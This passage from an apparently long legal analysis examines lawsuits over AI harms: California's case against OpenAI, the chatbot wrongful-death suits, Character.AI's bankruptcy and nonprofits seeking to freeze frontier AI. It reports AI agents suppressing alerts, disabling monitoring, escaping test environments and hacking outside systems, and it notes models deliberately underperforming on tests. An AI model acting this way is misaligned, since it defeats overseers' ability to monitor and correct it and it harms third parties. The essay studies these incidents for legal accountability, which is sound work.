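
### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the attack, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI's formal response probably isn't due before mid-December, because California normally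 gives defendants 30 days to respond after they are served with the complaint.

The point about other labs is a fair criticism of Bonta's choice of defendant, and it may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. It doesn't answer the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own tests. Openness about the problem since July doesn't make earlier statements true either, but it may persuade a judge that a strict order is unnecessary.

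Bonta uses some of that openness against the company. The complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If admissions like these hurt a developer in court, other developers may publish less, unless the law requires them to report such incidents.

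### Whether the case uses the 2025 conditions or SB 53

The first page of Bonta's complaint cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute. The introduction doesn't mention the 2025 memorandum or SB 53, though either could still become relevant.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated its internal policies. OpenAI's SB 53 framework has to cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models. If the policies were part of that framework, he could add the breach to his UCL claim as an "unlawful" practice. SB 53's duty to report incidents is less useful to him because it didn't cover the attack. KQED notes that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

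The connection with the 2025 conditions is closer than the introduction suggests. Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI agreed that its directors would ignore financial interests in safety decisions. If Bonta could prove that the directors themselves put growth first, he would have good grounds to claim that OpenAI broke the agreement. The memorandum preserves both sides' rights in other litigation, so he can bring that claim separately.

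He may have left the memorandum out because it has no penalties. He may also not want to draw attention to a deal he approved a year before accusing the company of recklessness. Approving a company's structure gives an attorney general a reason not to find fault with it later. In September 2025, a month before he signed, he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety and by OpenAI's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

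### What attorneys general gain from suing

Attorneys general can sue over a danger that has hurt few people so far, because they have no client to satisfy and don't need to profit from a case, though the job brings other incentives.

**Elections.** Voters choose the attorney general in 43 states. The eight states sued OpenAI 20 days before the election of November 3, 2026, and six of them were due to elect an attorney general that day. The timing looks political, although that doesn't make the allegations less likely to be true. Bonta sued 13 days after the election, so he can't have been seeking votes in it. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and Bonta is a Democrat, so party loyalty doesn't explain the suits.

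Publicity can warn users and bring witnesses forward, but it also makes it embarrassing to drop a claim that turns out to be weak. Four of the eight attorneys general announced their suits together at the Iowa Capitol, where Bird quoted Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. The remark suited a press conference, but it could hurt the legal case because it shows Altman publicly acknowledging that his product has risks. Bonta titled his announcement *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his weekly newsletter as saying that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". He stated this as a fact, though no court has found it.

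*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety two months before the October suits. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement may have made states more eager to bring such cases. California law reserves penalties under its Unfair Competition Law for enforcing consumer protection laws, so penalties from one case help fund the next. This helps an underfunded office, but may also lead it to prefer a large payment to a smaller one with strict and expensive testing rules.

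A state may also want to keep the company it polices. Six of the nine opening clauses of Bonta's memorandum concern OpenAI's ties to California or what the state gains from them, such as jobs, investment and tax revenue. The first numbered condition keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California. None of this makes a model safer. Delaware has a similar interest because it earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. An attorney general in Iowa or Kansas has less to lose if OpenAI moves or shrinks.

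States also differ in resources. California's complaint lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta, and few small states could assign that many to one case. The eight states that sued in October partly solved this problem by sharing counsel. Under the 2025 memorandum, Bonta can charge the foundation for expert help only when he reviews a transaction that requires notice, so he can't charge it for help investigating an escaped agent.

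Most of the state suits concern children, suicide and bad medical advice, and critics might expect elected officials to concentrate on such harms because voters easily understand them. But *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the October suits also cover OpenAI's rogue agents. Some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values. Bonta's suit is mostly about the testing of models that the public had never used.

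That testing became a political issue because an attack made the news. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI released three models without the risk tiers it had promised is harder to explain to voters and involves no known victim. Bonta has announced no case over it.

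## Do suits by injured users make products safer?

Developers have announced new protections soon after the best-known suits by users and their families, sometimes on the same day. The suits probably sped up some of those changes, but reporters, legislators and regulators were asking for much the same things. None of the leading chatbot cases has reached a jury.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

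Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, in the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had started using the app in April 2023. She alleged that he fell in love with a character modeled on a *Game of Thrones* heroine and came to believe she was real. He quit his basketball team and spent more time alone. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, thought social media was the problem. According to Garcia, he was exchanging messages with the character moments before he took his own life in February 2024.

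In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of the defendants' motions to dismiss (*Order*, 2025). She first had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally don't apply product liability to words and ideas, so someone who follows bad advice in a book can't bring a product claim against the publisher. Conway therefore allowed Garcia to bring product claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas expressed in its characters' conversations. The design claims covered the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms that the company had programmed into its characters.

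Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks this line is illusory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves a form of expression. His objection is strongest for the mannerisms, because when a character stammers to seem nervous, the stammer is both a design feature and part of the text. It is much weaker for age checks, which operate before the conversation starts. (Goldman wrote that the Constitution forbids the government to require age checks online. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites.)

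The defendants also argued that the First Amendment bars all the claims, because users have a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, since speech has to express something and the defendants hadn't explained how text from a language model does. Goldman considers this plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. The free speech group FIRE called her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

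A higher court might well rule that the output is speech. Some claims would still survive, because the law already holds people liable for some speech, such as fraud and defamation. An age check also restricts who can use the app more than what it can output.

Garcia's claim for failure to warn depended on what she would have done if warned. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app, and Conway accepted this for the time being. Conway also allowed the negligence claim, on the basis that the company had created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control it. This mattered because Florida law doesn't usually hold one person responsible for another's suicide. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentionally causing Garcia emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at her son.

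### The claims against Google

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot model at Google. Garcia alleged that Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety policies, and that the founders then left to start their own company. Google later supplied the specialized chips and cloud services that the app ran on. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google and Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal, and Google rehired both founders.

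Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway allowed two theories of liability. Under one, Google was like the maker of a car part who helps build the part into a defective car. Under the other, it knowingly gave substantial help to a company distributing a dangerous product. Conway thought it plausible that Google knew of the danger because its employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words.

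Goldman fears that companies could be liable for whatever others build on their models, and so might stop offering access. But Conway relied on unusually close ties between the two companies, including services fitted to Character.AI's specific needs. Ordinary customers of a model developer don't have such close ties. The use of the employees' warnings is more worrying because it gives other companies a reason not to write such warnings down, as van der Merwe and colleagues predicted.

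A court filing on January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms weren't immediately available. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers promised to keep working together on youth safety, but without the terms outsiders can't tell whether the families obtained any enforceable change to the app. The settlement also meant no appeals court would review Conway's ruling in Garcia's case.

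### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. It was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines' *Complaint* combines claims for strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

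They allege that ChatGPT cut Adam off from his family and encouraged his suicidal thinking over several months. They also say that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

OpenAI's main defense is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, which it says a full reading of the chats shows. In its answer that November, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

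Both sides rely on the same chat logs. If ChatGPT referred Adam to help 100 times, OpenAI can say its safeguard worked, and the Raines can say the system detected the danger 100 times and carried on. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves, because under California law a defect only has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause. The Raines will find it harder to persuade a jury that a safer design would probably have saved him. An expert could send the same messages to a redesigned model and show that it responds better, but nobody can test how Adam would have reacted.

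Developers could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else wrote. In the federal social media cases, the defendants argued that it barred all the product claims. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order granting and denying in part*, from November 2023, let the plaintiffs sue over weak age checks and parental controls, but not over some features more closely tied to publishing, such as endless feeds. Section 230 should protect a chatbot developer less than a social network, because the developer's own model writes the replies. It is also awkward to combine with a free speech defense, because the company would have to say that the words are someone else's for one purpose and its own for the other. The defendants in *Garcia* avoided this problem by relying on listeners' rights.

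The Raines' case has moved slowly since OpenAI answered. Other families asked the California courts to handle their suits together, and OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines objected. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined twelve cases on February 3 and paused them until a new judge took over. During the pause, neither side could ask the court to make the other hand over evidence. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

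Coordinating the cases means each family doesn't have to fight separately for the same documents, and it sends appeals to a single court. But the Raines, who sued first, now share a proceeding with more than 30 other plaintiffs. Their case was still pending in December 2026, ten months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from ChatGPT.

### Later suits over deaths and violence

The first eight coordinated suits involved the deaths of five people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Later plaintiffs have sued over medical advice and over violence against people who weren't using ChatGPT.

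| Alleged harm | Where the case is | Last reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48) | San Francisco, coordinated | Leadership team approved, August 2026 |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself | Her estate's suit is coordinated; his estate's is in federal court | Federal judge refused to pause or dismiss, April 2026 |
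| Stalking of a woman by a ChatGPT user | San Francisco | Temporary order, April 2026 |
| Shooting at Florida State University, April 2025 | Federal court in Florida | OpenAI asked for dismissal, September 2026 |
| Overdose after advice about drugs | California | Filed May 2026 |
| Death of Mathias Habib (15) | San Francisco | Filed October 2026; lawyers expect it to join the coordinated cases |
| Epilepsy death after advice on reducing medication | California | Filed October 2026 |

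Plaintiffs find it harder to hold a developer responsible for violence against others than for harm to the user. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the Florida gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Soelberg case, Judge Richard Seeborg noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the developer knew about, which may differ for self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

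In the stalking case, a judge issued a rare order about how OpenAI runs its service. The company had already suspended the alleged stalker's account, and the judge told it to keep the suspension in place for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order may have protected one woman, but it did not change the product for anyone else.

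### What changed after the suits

| Date | Suit or other pressure | Product change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI publicizes a pop-up that refers users to a suicide hotline, and promises reminders after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Within days it announces a separate model for teenagers; reports for parents follow in March 2025 |
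| April 2025 | Users complain that ChatGPT flatters them; no injury suit yet | OpenAI withdraws the update responsible |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI describes plans for better crisis responses the same day |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies; parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts its companion chatbot law; senators propose a ban on such chatbots for minors | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
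| January 2026 | *Garcia* settles; suits against OpenAI continue | OpenAI starts rolling out age prediction |

The timing of OpenAI's response to *Raine* is the best evidence that lawsuits make products safer. Adam Raine had been dead for more than four months when his parents sued, and within hours OpenAI published plans that included parental controls. A company can't design parental controls that quickly, so OpenAI must have been working on some of them already. The suit more likely affected when OpenAI announced and launched the controls than whether it built them.

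Companies have also changed chatbots because of bad publicity, without an injury suit. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because users complained. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and within about two weeks Meta said it would train them not to.

But publicity often begins with a lawsuit. The public learned what ChatGPT had written to Adam because his parents put it in their complaint. When Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate that September, she attached her own complaint and the company's motion to dismiss as exhibits. Because the families used their suits to start both press coverage and legislation, the three shouldn't be treated as independent causes and compared to see which did the most.

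Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is the largest change and the hardest to attribute. It came a year after Garcia sued, 16 days after California's governor signed the chatbot law and one day after senators introduced their bill. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It had a reason not to credit the lawsuits, because doing so could look like an admission, but the dates fit its explanation better than a response to any one suit.

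These changes did not necessarily prevent deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its updated model responded as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. This is evidence of a safer product, but OpenAI chose the test, which measures the model's replies rather than what happened to users. Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager accepts. Age limits also shut out teenagers whom the product wasn't harming.

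The changes also follow the injuries people have sued over. Most of the early cases concerned suicide and emotional dependence, and so did most of the new safeguards. The woman with epilepsy died in 2026, after those safeguards were in place. Her parents allege that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If they are right, earlier lawsuits had done little to make the developer look for the next danger, and Weil expected that search to be the main benefit of liability.

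### The social media verdicts

Juries have decided similar claims against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. *Ensuring AI Safety*, by Tech Justice Law, the nonprofit that represents many of the chatbot plaintiffs, describes the verdict as one about "intentional design choices".

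A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found in the state's consumer protection case that Meta misled residents about children's safety, and it set civil penalties of $375 million. A government can recover much more by counting violations than one user can by proving an injury, here $375 million compared with $6 million.

Meta takes in about $200 billion a year, or $4.2 million roughly every 11 minutes and $375 million about every 16 hours. Neither verdict required a design change, because juries award money and only a judge can order a company to alter its product. New Mexico left its requests for design changes to a later stage of the case, before a judge.

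The Los Angeles verdict matters more as a forecast, because the case was a test for thousands of others. Awards of $6 million in 3,000 cases would total $18 billion, which happens to be what Meta agreed to pay in its August settlement over children's safety. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' later claims against OpenAI closely resemble those against Meta.

The verdict should encourage chatbot plaintiffs, especially on causation. The jury found that design was a substantial factor in the woman's harm even though Meta blamed other problems in her life, much as OpenAI does in *Raine*. Chatbot plaintiffs also have one continuous record of the chatbot's messages to the victim. But the Los Angeles plaintiff was alive to describe her experience, and the victims in the death cases are not. Jurors may also be less willing to blame a design for a suicide than for anxiety or depression.

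### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed the high cost of its business and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". So the suits contributed, but the company was also spending more than it earned.

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims have to seek a share of whatever is left. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. If 50 people each proved $5 million of harm, $32 million would cover less than 13% of the total, even before the company paid its lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Insurance might add something. Families who settled in January are better off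 if the company paid them before it filed.

Google and the founders haven't filed for bankruptcy, so under the Supreme Court's Purdue ruling a bankruptcy court can't shield them from claimants who don't consent. Conway's decision to keep Google in the case could therefore prove the most valuable part of her ruling for future victims. The threat of liability reached the company itself late, since no one sued until after its founders had gone back to Google under the $2.7 billion deal.

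A buyer in bankruptcy usually takes the business free of old claims, so the new owner could run much the same service without owing its earlier victims anything, though it would be liable for new injuries. To fill part of this gap, a large group of state attorneys general told the court on October 14 that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They reserved the right to object but did not object at that point. Bankruptcy pauses lawsuits against the company, but governments can still enforce safety and consumer laws against it, although they can't collect money from it outside the bankruptcy.

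The app had more than 20 million monthly users, many of whom had told it things they might not tell anyone else. In a bankruptcy, the company can sell those chats as an asset. Forty-two attorneys general objected to such a sale in November, TechSpot reported. The company says user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

Excluding children's data from the sale protects their privacy, but their chats may also be the best evidence of how the app treated them. If the company deleted the chats once the sale closed, a family that hadn't yet sued might never be able to prove what happened. The old company still has to preserve evidence for claims it knows about, but it will soon have few staff and little reason to spend money on storage. Internal safety reports and employees' messages are at similar risk. The court could order someone to keep a sealed copy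 that only claimants and investigators could use, and the families' lawyers would be wise to request that order before the sale closes.

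## Can a court stop dangerous development before the harm occurs?

The families who sued over chatbots did so after someone had died. Damages can still help them and make a company more careful, but damages awarded after a catastrophe would come too late. An injunction can stop dangerous development before the harm occurs, if a judge is willing to grant one because of a risk.

In September 2026 Florida asked the judge in its case against OpenAI for a temporary injunction that would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. But after Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had additional safeguards (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier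 AI Development*, 2026).

It is unclear how much the motion contributed to that pause, because OpenAI's agents had been escaping from its tests and the company had its own reasons to stop. No judge ordered the pause, so OpenAI can restart whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough.

### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked for much more when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want one order that would stop the defendants from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than the best one they had when the suit began. A second order would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously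 conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Florida would let OpenAI keep building models under outside supervision, but the orders the nonprofits want, as reported, include no condition that a developer could meet to resume.

The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The table lists each practice with the point developers seem most likely to dispute.

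| Practice | What has happened so far | Likely dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems | Developers are working toward it | No statute forbids it |
| Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | Developers are working toward it | No statute forbids it, and people define it differently |
| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | The systems are in use; the catastrophe is a prediction | How likely a catastrophe is |
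| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Agents have attacked several outside systems | Whether a test inside the company counts as "deploying" |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Agents have escaped from test environments | Whether better containment would be enough |

A practice is "unlawful" under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) only if it breaks some other law, and the nonprofits rely on public nuisance law. California's Civil Code defines nuisance to include anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property. Swenson reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems, an accusation that closely follows that definition. A private plaintiff can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury.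 The UCL may offer a way around that rule, because it lets private plaintiffs base claims on some laws that they couldn't enforce directly.

*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the complaint also calls the practices "unfair". A business practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. California courts disagree about the test, but under one common version the judge weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, which would make the benefits of AI a central issue in the case.

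Meta declined to comment, and the other companies didn't immediately respond to reporters. No judge has ruled on the suit, and the companies' formal responses probably aren't due before mid-December.

### The executives' warnings

The complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2025 put the chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk has said that AI could cause "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Courts usually admit a party's own statements as evidence against it. These statements are good evidence that the AI companies knew about the danger, which matters in a nuisance case. In the lead paint case, the manufacturers were liable because they had promoted a product they knew was hazardous.

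The statements are weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Amodei's figure covers everything that might go badly, whichever developer causes it. A judge deciding whether to stop one company's next model would need to know how much that model adds to the risk.

Some of the quotations are also old. Sam Altman said in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Tamlyn Hunt, a Hawaii resident, used the same remark to justify an earlier suit against OpenAI, but conceded in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking. The plaintiffs, including Irreplaceable Education Fund, have stronger evidence in the incidents they describe, such as an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health database.

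### Whether the nonprofits have lost money or property

Until 2004 anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and then offering to settle for cash. California voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The rule doesn't apply to state attorneys general such as Bonta.

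No catastrophe has happened, so the nonprofits can't claim losses from one and rely instead on what they have spent. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors deal with an insurer's restrictions on referrals. The court ruled that this time was a loss of money or property. An organization can sue on this basis if it spent the resources responding to a threat to its existing mission and would have needed to spend them even without a lawsuit.

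That ruling gives the nonprofits a good chance of meeting Proposition 64's standing requirement. The developers will probably argue that advocacy groups are supposed to spend money on advocacy. That argument should work better against the Alliance for Secure AI, which exists to deal with AI risk, than against Public Citizen, which has campaigned on many consumer issues since 1971. The nonprofits also have to connect their spending to the practices they want to stop, which is easier for staff time spent responding to an actual cyberattack than for time spent on concerns about superintelligence.

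Nonprofits have a much harder time establishing standing in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that an organization can't create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. California's courts don't have to follow that rule. If the defendants moved the case to federal court and that court found that the nonprofits lacked standing, the case should go back to San Francisco rather than end.

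In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Hunt, who had no lawyer, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. The court dismissed the case in September 2025, relying on earlier rulings that a plaintiff needs a personal stake in the dispute and that expertise is no substitute. Hunt apparently tried again. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reported that a judge in Hawaii told OpenAI in October to answer a new request to block the use of AI in the state.

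### Whether anyone is breaking the law yet

OpenAI argued in Hunt's case that nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The nonprofits can expect the same argument. Their best answer is that the UCL lets a court stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. A judge can therefore act before a company carries out its plan, but only if the planned conduct would be unlawful.

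Courts have occasionally stopped a nuisance before it hurt anyone. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a chemical waste site and made its owner dig up the waste, although the company had permits from the state's environmental agency. The site was above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground would probably sink and release the chemicals. One of the judges added that courts should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe.

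That principle would help the nonprofits a great deal. If judges looked only at expected harm, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would justify an order as readily as a 20% chance of a $10 billion accident, because the expected harm in both cases is $2 billion. But the judge would still need evidence for the 0.2%. The Wilsonville experts could study the mine and list the chemicals, whereas AI experts disagree about both the chance of a catastrophe and how it would happen.

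The nonprofits have a stronger argument when they rely on what agents have already done. Their complaint describes an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to Philadelphia police. The nonprofits also allege that several developers were investigating thousands of attacks and similar losses of control. However, the four incidents they name after the one at Hugging Face involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so a judge would need separate evidence to restrain Google, Meta or SpaceX.

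An injunction also has to fit the wrong. If agents escape because a test environment is badly built, the obvious order is to build a better one, and Bonta could get that without halting development. The nonprofits reply that no lesser order would work, because the developers have "no reliable method to control their AI systems". Hetzscholdt objects that developers may be able to control systems they don't fully understand, as people do with aircraft and medicines. This seems right in general, but it doesn't show that today's controls are adequate. The further escapes since July are the nonprofits' best evidence that they aren't.

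### An order that a judge could enforce

A company can be in contempt only if the order told it clearly what not to do. In April 2026 a woman asked the San Francisco court to order OpenAI to cut off a ChatGPT user who she said was stalking her, and to ensure that he had opened no new accounts (*Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026)). A judge can check whether an account is open much more easily than whether a model is "more capable" than the best one a company had on November 12, because a new model may be better at chemistry and worse at hacking. The same model can also do more if the developer gives it better tools or more time.

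The nonprofits could answer that a judge can use a measurable substitute. The order might limit the computing power used in training, the measure SB 53 uses to define which models it covers, or set a maximum score on named tests. However, developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, and a model can do badly on a test on purpose. A technical expert appointed by the judge could update the limits, but would then be doing much of a regulator's job.

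The second order, against using AI systems to direct AI research, at least concerns something the company does. But engineers routinely use AI to write code and run experiments, so the parties would argue about how much human involvement keeps research from being autonomous. Requiring a named person to approve each training run would be easy to check, but that person could approve runs without much thought unless they had the time and knowledge to review the plans.

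A final injunction might also take years, so the nonprofits would probably need a preliminary one to stop the next model. California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime, and a strong case on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other. That helps plaintiffs who allege an enormous harm. But a private plaintiff who gets a preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A freeze could cost five developers billions of dollars, far more than four nonprofits could guarantee. The state doesn't have to post a bond, which is a strong practical reason to leave such requests to attorneys general.

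### Whether the judge should leave it to legislators

California judges can refuse an injunction under the UCL if granting it would make them decide complex economic policy or do an agency's work. For this reason, an appeals court refused in 2001 to review how a health insurer paid a group of doctors. A freeze on frontier AI is a far larger decision. It would affect patients waiting for new medicines, businesses that use the models, and competition with China, interests that neither the nonprofits nor the defendants represent. Developers outside the suit could also continue their work.

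The nonprofits' best reply is that Congress has given nobody the job of limiting frontier AI, so courts have no agency to defer to. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), by contrast, the US Supreme Court refused to let states use federal nuisance law to limit power plants' carbon emissions because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. On September 29, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that asks developers to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction.

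The developers could point to California's SB 53, which requires them to publish safety frameworks but bans nothing. But the California Supreme Court has distinguished conduct the legislature permits from conduct it merely hasn't prohibited, and only the first is safe from the UCL. SB 53 doesn't expressly permit anyone to build a dangerous model. This may keep the case alive, but the judge would still have to decide how much risk is too much and when a freeze should end. Lawyers also urged caution about suits to prevent an AI catastrophe in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published before the nonprofits sued.

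A court order would have an advantage over a voluntary slowdown because it is much harder to accuse companies of collusion when a judge has told them to stop. Swenson reports that some chief executives say they would support slowing down, but users have already brought an antitrust suit against four developers for allegedly agreeing to do so.

### The frost bacteria and the particle collider

Courts have ruled on requests to stop risky science before. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a University of California experiment in which scientists would spray genetically altered bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued, and a federal judge stopped the experiment in 1984.

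The appeals court upheld that part of the order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) because NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the plot. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of what they do. The court didn't decide whether the bacteria were dangerous, and it threw out the trial judge's wider order barring NIH from approving any other deliberate release.

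The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, after further reviews, and no environmental damage followed. In hindsight, the suit delayed a harmless experiment by about three years, but NIH hadn't done the work needed to know it was harmless.

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the border of France and Switzerland. They feared it might create a black hole or another object that would destroy the Earth. They relied on the same environmental law, because the United States had paid $531 million toward a machine that cost about $5.8 billion. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed the case that September, 16 days after scientists first sent a beam around the machine. She ruled that paying about 9% of the cost without controlling the project didn't make it a major federal action, so the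 law required no review. She recognized that the scientific debate mattered to more people than physicists, but said Congress hadn't passed the law so that federal courts could host that debate.

An appeals court agreed in 2010 that Wagner couldn't sue. It said that a speculative fear of future harm isn't enough for standing, and that the lack of an American environmental review would not cause the harm he feared, the destruction of the Earth.

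Sancho and Wagner alleged a far greater harm than Rifkin did, and they lost. Rifkin won because an agency had a duty to examine a danger before it acted and hadn't done so. A judge can compare a duty like that with the file without having to choose between experts. (Rifkin might find it harder today. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about genetically modified alfalfa that a missing review doesn't automatically justify an injunction, and in 2025 it told judges to defer heavily to agencies about how much they must study.)

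### Suing over a skipped step

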